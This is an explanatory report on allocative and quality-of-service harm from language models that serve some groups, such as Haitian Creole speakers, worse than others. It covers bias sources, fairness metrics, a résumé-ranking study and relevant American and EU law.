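# Allocative harm from language models that serve some groups of users worse than others

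## What allocative harm means and how a language model can cause it

Allocative harm (some writers prefer "allocational") is an unfair loss of resources or opportunities that a group of people suffers because of how a system works. The term comes from research on automated decisions, such as software that turns down loan applications. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can also cause this harm without making decisions about people. Institutions do use them to make such decisions, but far more often people use them to get help, and an assistant that helps one group less well than another can leave that group worse off.

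Suppose Dana and Marie are both unmarried, earn the same wage and pay the whole cost of a home for one child. Each asks the same assistant which filing status to use on her American income tax return. Dana writes in English, and the assistant tells her that she probably qualifies as "head of household" and lists the conditions to check. Marie writes in Haitian Creole, the only language she writes well, and the assistant tells her to file as single. Head of household carries a larger standard deduction and wider low-rate tax brackets, so Marie overpays by, say, $800. She may also spend an evening rephrasing the question, or pay a tax preparer once she stops trusting the answer.

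This case is made up, but real assistants have made similar mistakes. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) note that the chatbots of TurboTax and H&R Block got simple questions about filing status wrong, and that New York City's chatbot told business owners they could take a cut of their employees' tips, which is illegal. Such errors raise a question of fairness when they affect one group more often than others. When the researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, it gave lower-quality responses to prompts in several less prestigious varieties of English, and typos in the prompts made the difference worse.

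One bad answer to one user is weak evidence that a model serves that user's group worse, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days. The relevant evidence is a quality gap, which is a measured difference in how well a model helps two groups that make equivalent requests.

### Where the terms come from

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm in a 2017 paper, "The Problem with Bias". *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) summarises the distinction: a system causes allocative harm when it withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups, and representational harm when it stigmatises or stereotypes them.

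Crawford brought the idea to a much larger audience the same year with "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote at the machine-learning conference NIPS. As Gizmodo reported, she illustrated allocative harm with an imaginary bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Her example of representational harm was a real one, Google Photos labelling black people as gorillas. She said this kind of harm "can take place regardless of whether resources are being withheld". Representational harm can also lead to allocative harm. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that searches for names common among black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, and an employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advertisement may reject the applicant.

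According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford also made the stronger claim that biases which cause representational harm are at the root of all forms of allocative harm. Marie's case is hard to reconcile with that claim. The assistant may have failed her only because its developer had little Creole text to train it on, and a demeaning picture of Haitians may have played no part. A defender could answer that the shortage is itself a kind of erasure, since the developer built the system as though Creole speakers did not exist. That answer saves the claim, but it stretches "representational" to cover nearly every way a group can be disadvantaged.

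Allocative harm drew most of the early technical work, and Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, offer a reason. They describe such harms as discrete, transactional and easy to quantify, and give the example of a woman who gets a lower credit limit than her husband despite their shared financial history. Representational harms are slow and diffuse by comparison. Edenberg and Wood add that American courts apply antidiscrimination law rather narrowly, to demonstrable allocative harm in employment, housing, education and credit. Marie's $800 is as easy to count as a credit limit, but there was no transaction in which anyone refused her anything.

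What happens to Marie at the keyboard is a third category, quality-of-service harm. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks for *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) and defined it as the harm that occurs when a system disproportionately underperforms for groups of people along lines such as disability, ethnicity, gender identity and race. They found three forms of it in the literature, and Marie could suffer all three in one evening. Alienation is the frustration of using a product that plainly was not built with you in mind. Increased labour is the extra effort some people must put in to make the product work. One speech-recognition study in the review found word error rates of 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and people who get the higher error rates learn to change how they talk. The third form is the loss of some or all of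 the benefit of the service.

### Deciding about people and helping them

A language model can cause allocative harm by two routes, and they call for different investigations.

A language model can cause allocative harm when an institution uses its output to make a decision about a person, such as whether an applicant gets an interview. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, collect examples such as models that match speakers of marginalised dialects with less prestigious jobs, automated exam scoring that performs differently for students whose backgrounds were missing from the training data, and skewed judgments about who should get a credit card or a passport. The person who loses out may never see the model or know that it played a part.

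A model's output causes a loss only when it affects who gets a resource. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) examined ten language models on two allocation tasks. It found that common bias measures, which compare groups by their average performance or by the distance between their score distributions, did not reliably capture disparities in who got the resource. For example, if fifty people apply for a job and the employer interviews two, only the top of the ranking affects who gets an interview, and two groups with almost equal average scores may be far from equally represented there.

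On the assistance route, the user is the person who loses out. She gets less help than someone else would have and acts on it, so she files the wrong form, misses a deadline or never learns that she could have applied. The harm is hard to notice because it happens through her own choices and she receives no rejection letter. Marie never sees Dana's answer, and Dana has no reason to think hers was unusual. Both routes can also affect the same person, as when one model gives a job applicant poor help with a cover letter and another model then ranks the letter. The rest of this report is mainly about the assistance route.

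### Is worse help an allocative harm?

Researchers agree that it can be unfair for a language model to serve some groups of users worse than others, but they disagree about which kind of harm this is. The kind of harm affects what an investigator has to prove.

Some sources treat quality-of-service harm as separate from allocative harm, most clearly the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for assessing and reducing unfairness in machine learning. The guide's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines quality-of-service harm as arising when a system works less well for one person than for another, "even if no opportunities, resources, or information are extended or withheld". By this definition, an auditor can establish harm by showing that Creole speakers get worse tax answers, without finding out what happened to anyone's tax bill. This makes the audit easier, but it doesn't count the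 $800 as part of the harm unless somebody makes a separate case for it.

Allocative harm and quality-of-service harm can overlap because some definitions of allocative harm include withheld information. Fairlearn counts withholding information as allocation harm, and so do Shelby and colleagues. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) gives quality of service its own entry, but defines one form of allocative harm as unequal access to the information or resources people need to take part equitably in society. The correct filing status is surely information of that sort. Dana got it and Marie did not, so Marie's wrong answer fits both categories. Fairlearn also accepts that harms can overlap.

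A larger group of authors treats poor service as a cause of allocative harm. Shelby and colleagues observe that degraded service in a consequential setting, such as a video job application, can lead to allocative harm. Ziems and colleagues write that performance disparities "may cascade" into allocative harm, and give unequal wages as a possible result once people depend on language models at work. An earlier paper, *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), describes a longer chain in which representational harm leads to unequal performance, which then leads to the denial of a resource or opportunity.

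In Marie's case, the causal view classifies the wrong answer as a quality-of-service harm and the $800 overpayment as an allocative harm. It also separates the two harms in a case that the other positions blur. Suppose she takes the answer to a free tax clinic, where a volunteer corrects it. She loses an afternoon but no money, so she suffers a quality-of-service harm without a tax loss. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) offers useful terms for this distinction. It treats all harms from language systems as real-world effects of the system's output, and divides these into first-order effects, which occur as the system produces the output, and second-order effects, which come later. The bad advice is a first-order effect, and the overpayment, which Marie makes when she files, is a second-order effect. The causal view requires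 more evidence, because someone must trace the lost money back to the wrong answer.

One can also argue that help is itself a resource, so an assistant that helps some users less well is already allocating it unequally. People pay accountants, lawyers and tutors for help. If a free assistant does part of an accountant's job well for Dana and badly for Marie, Dana has received something with a market price and Marie has not, whatever either of them does next. Ziems and colleagues come close to this view when they call the gap an "inequitable distribution of utility", but they treat allocative harm as a possible result of the gap.

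Giving some users worse help can be allocative harm even though a model's help is not scarce in the way mortgages are, and a good answer for Dana takes nothing from Marie. The 2017 definition requires withholding but not scarcity. The things that make answers good are also scarce, because a developer has a limited budget for collecting text, hiring raters and testing, and spends it on some languages ahead of others. The breadth of the term is more troublesome than the lack of scarcity. If all help is a resource, then slightly worse film recommendations count as allocative harm too, and the term loses its force. Shelby and colleagues suggest a limit by tying allocative harm to domains that affect material well-being, such as housing, work, credit, education and health care, which would include tax advice but exclude film recommendations.

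*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) sorts papers on bias in language technology by the harm they were concerned with, and classes differences in system performance between social groups as representational harm. This is surprising, because the team included Barocas and Wallach, two of the four people who first distinguished allocative from representational harm. The choice seems to have been partly practical. The team explains that the papers differed mainly in whether they dealt with stereotyping, and that most of the others were too unclear to sort more finely. In Marie's case, the label covers the message that people who write as she does are an afterthought, but not the financial harm.

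The causal view is the most useful for someone investigating a model, because it separates the answers, which a test can measure, from the loss, which still needs evidence. The argument that help is a resource is strongest where an assistant stands in for a professional the user could not afford. Whichever view one takes, the label on a published measurement is a poor guide to what it measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 791 measures from AI ethics research and found similar measures of group performance under both headings. It classified each measure by how its source article framed it.

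### How the gap gets into a model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits the user's text into tokens. Developers train the model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it scraped from the web. In post-training, developers tune the model on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing the text.

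Both stages depend on what people have written down and where. A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. Haitian Creole, for example, has more than ten million speakers but a small presence on the web. Differences within a language also matter. Harvey and colleagues define a dialect as a variety with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation that speakers of the language's other dialects can still understand. Examples include African American English, Indian English and Singaporean English. Pronunciation can affect typed text too, as in "iont" for "I don't". Politics plays a large part in which varieties count as proper languages and which are well represented on the web.

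Data coverage is the amount of training text that reflects a group's language, dialect, circumstances and needs. Even people who write standard English can have little coverage if few web pages deal with situations like theirs.

The technical name for the problem is representation bias. In the definition of Suresh and Guttag, it occurs when the sample used to develop a model under-represents some part of the population and the model then fails to generalise well to some of the people who use it. They describe three ways this comes about:

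- The developer has the wrong population in mind. Data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later.
- The population is right but contains small groups. If 5% of the adults in a medical dataset are pregnant, even a perfect sample gives the model less to learn from about them.
- The sampling is uneven. Hospitals may hold records only for patients who seemed ill enough to screen.

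ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, is an example of lopsided training data. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it did markedly worse at recognising a bridegroom, for example, in pictures from Pakistan or India. Post-training data can be just as lopsided. Ziems and colleagues describe OpenAssistant Conversations, a set of practice dialogues and ratings from more than 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages. Half of it was in English, and 89.1% of the annotators identified as male.

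Representation bias is one of seven sources of harm in Suresh and Guttag's framework, which covers a system from data collection to use. The framework is about machine learning in general, so the last column of the table below applies its categories to the tax question.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | How it might reach Marie |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but they record an unjust world | Public bodies published little in Creole for decades, and the training text faithfully reflects this |
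| Representation bias | The development sample holds too little from part of the population | Few Creole pages about tax enter the training text |
| Measurement bias | A recorded stand-in captures the real quality poorly, or more poorly for one group | Raters with weak Creole mark fluent answers as correct |
| Aggregation bias | One model treats alike groups that differ | The model reads a Creole word in its French sense |
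| Learning bias | Choices in training enlarge a gap | The developer shrinks the model to save money, and rarer languages suffer most |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not match the users | The developer tests tax questions only in English |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended purpose | A general chat assistant serves as a tax adviser |

Different sources of harm need different fixes, which Suresh and Guttag illustrate with a hypothetical example of two colleagues at a hospital. A researcher finds that her heart-attack detector misses more cases in women, so she adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the detector improves. Her co-worker has a tool for screening job applicants that underrates women. He also adds data on women, but the tool doesn't improve because it learns from skewed ratings that people assigned.

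They express the difference with a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* picks a development sample of *n* cases from a target population of *N*. Two more functions, *r* and *t*, turn the features and outcomes of interest, which nobody can observe directly, into ones that can be recorded. Training then produces a function *f* from the recorded features to the recorded outcomes. Representation bias comes from the choice of population or from *s*. Collecting more data changes *s*, so it fixed the heart-attack detector. The hiring tool's fault lay in *t*, which turned a candidate's real suitability into a human rating, so collecting more cases with the same *t* would not have fixed it.

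The scheme does not quite fit language models, because *s* selects texts rather than people. A million speakers who seldom write online contribute less text than a few thousand who write all day. How much of a quality gap comes from missing text is a separate empirical question.

### How seldom researchers have measured the loss

Researchers often mention allocative harm but have seldom measured it directly. Blodgett and colleagues gathered every paper they could find, up to May 2020, on bias in systems that process written language. Of the 146 papers, thirty gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or mitigating it. About 16% of the 146 named an immediate representational harm, such as a stereotype in a model's internal representation of words, alongside a more distant allocative one. When the immediate concern was stereotypes, the distant harm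 was usually a hypothetical effect on résumé filtering, which the papers often did not measure.

The later survey by Rismani and colleagues covered 791 measures from 257 articles, of which 198 (25.0%) concerned allocative harm and 53 (6.7%) quality of service. These figures look better than the earlier survey's, but the two are hard to compare because the newer one covers AI of every kind and counts measures rather than papers. It is still discouraging for Marie, because the survey found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system, such as the model or its training data, through to a harm that users experienced. Only 213 of the measures (about 27%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so a team that finds a gap will often have no agreed point at which to call it unacceptable.

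## Choosing the groups, the measure and the standard of fairness

The same answers can show a large quality gap, a small one or none, depending on which groups an investigator compares and how she scores the answers. She must also choose a moral standard for judging whether a gap is unfair, and the common standards can rank the same models in different orders. A team should make these choices before testing, because a team that picks its measure afterwards can usually find one that makes its model look good.

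### Which groups to compare

Users can be divided up in endless ways, and an investigator who tries enough of them will find some group that gets worse answers by chance alone. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, discusses a car-insurance model that wrongly predicts that drivers of red cars will have more costly accidents. Kong treats this as a business mistake rather than a moral wrong, though the overcharged drivers might disagree, because it is unrelated to structural inequality, meaning lasting social arrangements that systematically put some groups below others. Kong draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who lists ethnicity, language, citizenship status and sexuality among the identities on which such arrangements are based.

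That gives an investigator one reason to include Creole speakers. Another is that their data coverage is thin, so a gap is likely. The groups in the table below meet at least one of these conditions, but they differ in how easily an investigator can tell who belongs to them.

| Group | What reveals membership | How the label can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The language of the prompt | Bilingual people may write in English because the assistant handles their own language badly |
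| Dialect | Spelling, grammar and word choice | Many speakers switch to a standard variety for a formal question |
| English proficiency | Patterns of error, or a test score | A hurried native speaker makes errors too, and a careful learner may make few |
| Education | Usually only the user's own statement | A simply worded question is no proof of little schooling |
| Country | Account details or an internet address | A migrant may need the law of one country in the language of another |
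| Disability | Sometimes spelling or assistive software, mostly the user's own statement | Many disabilities leave no trace in text, and different ones call for different help |

Equivalent requests are also harder to define when users live in different countries. Someone in Ohio and someone in Kenya who ask about the minimum wage need different answers, so the investigator has to compare how good each answer is for the person who asked.

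Groups also overlap, and an average over a broad group can hide a much worse result for some of its members. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of tax questions correctly for everyone except Creole speakers with little schooling, for whom it answers 60% correctly. If they make up a fifth of Creole speakers, the average for all Creole speakers is 84%. A comparison by language alone then shows a gap of 6 percentage points, although the gap for Creole speakers with little schooling is 30 points.

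Testing every combination of groups soon requires a great deal of grading. Ten languages, three levels of schooling, five countries and a yes-or-no question about disability make 300 combinations, and fifty prompts for each would mean grading 15,000 answers. Even then, if the true accuracy for a combination is 80%, a sample of fifty has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Most teams will have to pick a few combinations where they have some reason to expect worse answers.

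### Finding out who belongs to a group

In a laboratory test, the researcher decides who the user is by writing the prompt in Creole or putting a particular name on a résumé. Cyberey and colleagues used 100 common first and last names for each group, chosen using Social Security and voter records. Such a test doesn't compromise anyone's privacy, but it measures the model's response to a name or to a translator's Creole, and a real user may write quite differently.

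A developer that wants to study real conversations must ask users which group they belong to or infer it. People who answer such questions may not be typical, and inference is often wrong when the group is small. Suppose 200 of an assistant's 10,000 users write in a certain dialect, and a classifier identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 180 people correctly and 490 incorrectly, so 27% of the flagged users belong to the group.

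Errors of this kind shrink the gap that the investigator sees. Let *p*(A) be the proportion of people labelled A who really belong to A, and *p*(B) the same for B. If the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with how well the assistant answers, then:

measured gap = true gap × (*p*(A) + *p*(B) − 1)

In the dialect example the two proportions are 0.998 and 0.269, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as about 5. But the assumption behind the formula is doubtful, because a classifier most easily detects the people who write the dialect most heavily. If those people also get the worst answers, the measured gap will be larger than the formula predicts.

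Inferring users' groups also puts their privacy at risk. A label such as "probably dyslexic" or "probably an immigrant" is sensitive information that the user never offered, and it can harm them if it leaks or if the developer later uses it for advertising. A wrong label can also do harm. An investigator can reduce the risk by keeping only group totals, but the safest course is to use constructed prompts, or volunteers if the question can't be answered with constructed prompts.

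### What to score

An answer can fail a user in several ways, and they need separate scores:

- Correctness covers whether the answer is true, complete enough to act on and right for this user's circumstances.
- Refusal includes outright refusals and replies that send the user to a professional without answering.
- Tone covers respect, and whether the assistant talks down to the user or simplifies what she did not ask it to simplify.
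- Cost is what the user pays in fees, plus the work of rephrasing and checking.
- Delay is the time from the first request to a usable answer, including any failed attempts.

One score is not enough, because accuracy on answered questions can hide a difference in refusals. Suppose people ask an assistant 100 tax questions in English and 100 in Creole. It answers all the English questions and gets 90 right. It refuses 50 of the Creole questions and gets 45 of the other 50 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 90% in both languages, but a Creole speaker is half as likely to get a correct answer.

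Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, give a similar warning about their own test, in which other language models judged the answers of eleven models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. A low harm score may reflect refusal or deflection instead of a safe and useful answer. They score bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability from 0 (no harm) to 1, and then combine the four scores:

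*H* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)(1 − *h*₄)

Four scores of 0.2 give a combined score of 0.59. The formula captures how small faults add up, but someone who sees only the 0.59 cannot tell whether the model was rude or wrong, and a developer would fix rudeness and errors differently.

Cost and delay are the easiest parts to overlook because they depend on what happens between the user and the system over several turns. Rismani and colleagues found that 321 of the 367 fairness measures in their survey (87.5%) assessed the model or its output. A test that grades one reply to one prompt would not measure the evening Marie spends rephrasing her question.

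### Formulas for the gap

*Q*(g) is the average score for group g, where A is the better-served group and B is the worse-served one. The last column of the table uses the example of an assistant that answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 75% in Creole, with a correct answer as the minimum acceptable level.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | *Q*(A) − *Q*(B) | 15 percentage points |
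| Ratio | *Q*(B) ÷ *Q*(A) | 0.83 |
| Worst-group performance | The smallest *Q*(g) among all the groups | 75% |
| Share below a minimum level | Answers to group g that score below the minimum ÷ all answers to group g | 10% in English, 25% in Creole |

The difference is the easiest to interpret. The ratio depends heavily on whether you count successes or failures. The same figures can give a success ratio of 0.83, which sounds tolerable, and show that Creole speakers get two and a half times as many wrong answers. Ratios also need a scale with a real zero. On a rating scale from 1 to 5, a 4 is not twice as good as a 2 in any clear sense.

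Chance affects measured worst-group performance more than one might expect. If an assistant serves forty groups equally well, with a true accuracy of 80% for each, and a test uses fifty prompts per group, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 68%. An investigator should therefore retest the apparent worst group with fresh prompts before drawing conclusions from its score.

All of these measures except the share below a minimum start from averages, which can hide rare but disastrous answers. Abhishek and colleagues therefore also report the average risk score of the worst 5% of answers, and they argue that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold on it. Their scores for the eleven models give this only modest support, because ranking the models by average risk and by the worst 5% produces the same order except for two adjacent models that swap places. They also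 grouped results by prompt, not by type of user, so the test doesn't show whether one group gets more of the worst answers. An investigator could find out by computing the same figure for each group.

### Equality, priority and sufficiency

Each formula goes with a view about what is wrong with a gap. Egalitarians think inequality itself is bad, so they look at the difference or ratio between groups. On the priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in a 1991 lecture, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Worst-group performance is an extreme version of this view because it counts only the lowest-scoring group. A milder version adds up the square roots of the scores, so a rise from 4 to 5 adds more to the total (0.24) than a rise from 8 to 9 (0.17).

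The third view is sufficiency, which Harry Frankfurt defended in a 1987 essay. It holds that everyone should have enough, and that inequality above that level is not a moral concern. The matching measure is the share of users whose service falls below a minimum. The weakness of this view is that somebody has to choose the minimum. An answer that leads to a correct return is a natural choice for tax advice, but there is no natural choice for help with a cover letter.

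The three views can favour three different models. The table below compares a developer's current model with two possible replacements. One gives worse answers in English and the same answers in Creole. The other has had more training and gives better answers on average in both languages. Scores run from 0 to 10, and the minimum acceptable score is 5.

| | Current model | Degraded model | Retrained model |
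|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in English | 9 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Average score in Creole | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Difference | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ratio | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Worst-group performance | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| English answers below the minimum | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| Creole answers below the minimum | 40% | 40% | 45% |

The degraded model does best on equality, with both the smallest difference and the highest ratio between groups. The retrained model does best on worst-group performance. The current model does best on sufficiency, because retraining improved answers that were already adequate and made a few others inadequate.

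The degraded model hardly seems an improvement, since it is worse for Dana and no better for Marie. Parfit pressed this levelling-down objection against egalitarians. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be good in one way, even when it benefits nobody. An egalitarian can accept this and reply that equality is only one value among several, so the degraded model is better in one respect but worse overall. That position is consistent, but it implies that a smaller difference is not enough to recommend a model. An investigator who reports the difference should therefore always report both groups' scores as well.

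A developer might answer the whole complaint by arguing that even a badly served user may do better with the assistant than with any alternative open to her. Suppose Dana could otherwise get advice from an accountant that would score 8, while Marie would have to rely on a cousin's guess that would score 2. With the current model they get 9 and 5, so Dana gains one point and Marie gains three. By this measure the assistant has reduced inequality, narrowing the gap between them from 6 points to 4, and withdrawing it would hurt Marie more than Dana.

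The reply is a good argument against withdrawing the assistant, but it depends on what users would otherwise have done, which somebody has to check. If Marie would otherwise have gone to a free tax clinic whose advice scores 8, a fluent wrong answer from the assistant leaves her three points worse off. A gain over the cousin's guess also doesn't show that she got a fair share of what the developer could have provided, since it could have spent a little less on polishing English and a little more on Creole. And when people compete for something such as a job, someone who gains less than the others can end up worse off than if nobody had gained anything.

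Kong instead connects fairness measures to moral views through equality of opportunity. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three versions of equality of opportunity. The narrow version requires that similarly qualified people have similar chances. Kong pairs it with calibration, which means that a given score predicts the same outcome rate in every group. The broad version concerns how society develops people's abilities, and corresponds to demographic parity, or equal selection rates. The textbook favours a middle version, which makes allowance for past injustice. This version corresponds to equal error rates, on the ground that errors are a burden and no group should carry more of it than others.

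The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals about twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, applied a different standard of fairness and answered that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both races. The middle one of the three versions suits an assistant best, because Marie bears the burden of a wrong answer.

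Kong objects that all three versions are about distribution, while people can also reasonably want to live as equals, without institutions that treat some of them as inferior. Philosophers call this relational equality, and it explains why tone belongs on the list of things to score. Marie would have grounds for complaint if an assistant talked down to her, even if it gave her the right filing status and she lost no money.

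### Measures for scarce places

Cyberey and colleagues found that common bias measures do not reliably predict who gets a scarce place. Their evidence comes from ten open models that are now old and mostly small: two versions each of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, two StableLM models, Starling and TinyLlama. The models ranged from 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

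In the résumé task, the model read a job description and a résumé and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the candidate was a good fit. The candidate's score was the probability the model gave to "Yes". GPT-3.5 wrote six résumés of varying strength for each of four jobs, in software, human resources, finance and retail. Each pool had eight candidates, one man and one woman from each of four groups: white, black, Asian and Hispanic.

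In the essay task, the models graded English essays on a scale of 1 to 5. Students from ten Asian countries and territories and a group of native speakers wrote the essays, which were about part-time jobs for students or a smoking ban in restaurants. Each pool held ten essays. The team then simulated 1,800 rounds of selection for résumés and 1,200 for essays, giving the available places in each round to the candidates with the highest scores.

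They measured the outcome in two ways. The demographic parity gap is the proportion of group A's candidates who get a place minus the proportion of group B's. The equal opportunity gap is the same subtraction restricted to qualified candidates. White men were the comparison group for résumés, and native speakers for essays. The team then checked four bias measures against these gaps:

- The average gap is the mean score of A minus the mean score of B.
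- Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two groups' score distributions differ.
- Earth mover's distance measures how far scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- Rank-biserial correlation takes every possible pair of one candidate from A and one from B. It is the proportion of pairs in which A's candidate scores higher, minus the proportion in which B's does.

The table gives the correlation between each measure and each gap, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

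| Measure | Résumés, parity gap | Résumés, opportunity gap | Essays, parity gap | Essays, opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Average gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the average gap was close to useless, with a correlation of 0.13 that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlation stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number of places rose from one to five. The measures did better on essays, probably because the essay scores were spread fairly evenly around the middle, while the résumé scores had a long tail of low values. A few extreme scores can move an average without changing who comes first.

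The measures' errors also differed by group. In the résumé task, every measure except rank-biserial correlation understated the disadvantage of white women. The average gap overstated the disadvantage of Hispanic men, while Jensen–Shannon divergence understated it. The three common measures often ranked more biased models as fairer than less biased ones, so a company that used them to choose a hiring model could end up with one of the most biased.

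Two groups can have the same average score but very different selection rates. Suppose five candidates from group A score 1, 7, 7, 7 and 8, and five from group B all score 6. Both groups average 6, so the average gap is 0. If the four highest scorers are selected, all four come from A, and the demographic parity gap is 0.8. Rank-biserial correlation does reflect A's advantage. A's candidate scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs and lower in 5, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

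Earth mover's distance is 2 here, which shows that the groups differ but not which group the difference favours. If A's scores were 11, 5, 5, 5 and 4, the distance would still be 2, but three of the four places would go to B.

Rank-biserial correlation can also miss a gap in who is selected. Suppose candidates in group A score 9, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and those in group B score 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4. Both groups average 5, and each wins eight pairs, with nine ties, so the difference in averages and the rank-biserial correlation are both 0. But if there is only one place, it goes to the candidate from A with a 9. The measure gives equal weight to pairs at the top and bottom of the ranking, while the employer looks only at the top. Its good results in the experiment are also partly to be expected, because both it and the selection depend only on the order of the scores. Where the number of places is known,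 it is safer to simulate the selection and measure the parity gap directly.

Rank-biserial correlation doesn't necessarily suit an assistant that helps people. If the first set of numbers is the quality of answers, and a usable answer needs at least 5, then the only user who got an unusable answer is in group A, even though A won every place when the numbers were candidates' scores. Good answers are not scarce, so for most requests what matters is whether each person's answer was good enough to act on, and the share of answers below a minimum measures that directly.

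### What American discrimination law covers

Disparate-impact liability is the part of American law that comes closest to regulating a quality gap. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, this liability arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected class. A claimant need not prove that the employer meant to discriminate. Once she shows that a particular selection procedure causes the disparity, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

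The usual numerical test is the ratio of each group's selection rate to that of the group with the highest rate. Under the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.6 and the procedure fails the test. The test is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow for small samples, in which a low ratio may be due to chance.

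By late 2026 the federal government was dismantling this framework. In June the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to the department, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose, and a claimant must identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. In July the government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules. The EEOC's proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule appears to have followed by early December.

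The statute has not changed. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private claimants and state agencies can still enforce it, and that rescission would remove employers' accepted method of defending a test but not their liability. The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC. Burrows, a former chair of the commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the old law suits AI screening well, because its standard for any screening device is whether the device measures what the job requires.

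These rules don't cover an assistant that merely gives Marie worse tax advice. Title VII covers what employers do to applicants and workers, and the four-fifths test compares selection rates, but the assistant isn't selecting anyone. A claim might be possible if an employer made applicants apply through a chatbot that helped some of them less well. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would have been the more natural enforcer for consumer products. In August 2026 it gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

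### American duties to people who speak little English

Duties to help people in other languages come with public funding. Title VI of the same 1964 act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal funds. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court held that San Francisco's schools had broken the law by giving no language help to about 1,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry who spoke no English. An executive order of 2000 directed federal agencies to make their services meaningfully accessible to people with limited English, and to issue guidance for the bodies they fund.

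Title VI remains in force, but these duties are now much weaker. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. President Trump revoked the executive order in March 2025, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

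Some narrower rules come closer to covering Marie's problem. A 2024 federal health-care rule required hospitals and insurers with federal funding to have a qualified human translator check machine translations of critical text. New York City's Local Law 30 of 2017 requires city agencies to translate their most commonly distributed documents into ten languages, including Haitian Creole. It is unclear whether a reply that a chatbot writes on the spot counts as such a document.

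A public body that puts an assistant on its website may therefore have some obligation to Creole speakers, but a company that sells Marie the same assistant for use at home generally does not, because her subscription is not a federally funded programme.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates training data directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires their data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and suited to where the system will be used and on whom. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to lead to discrimination. The article sets no numerical threshold like the one in the four-fifths test, so a developer has to decide what "sufficiently" means and be ready to defend the decision.

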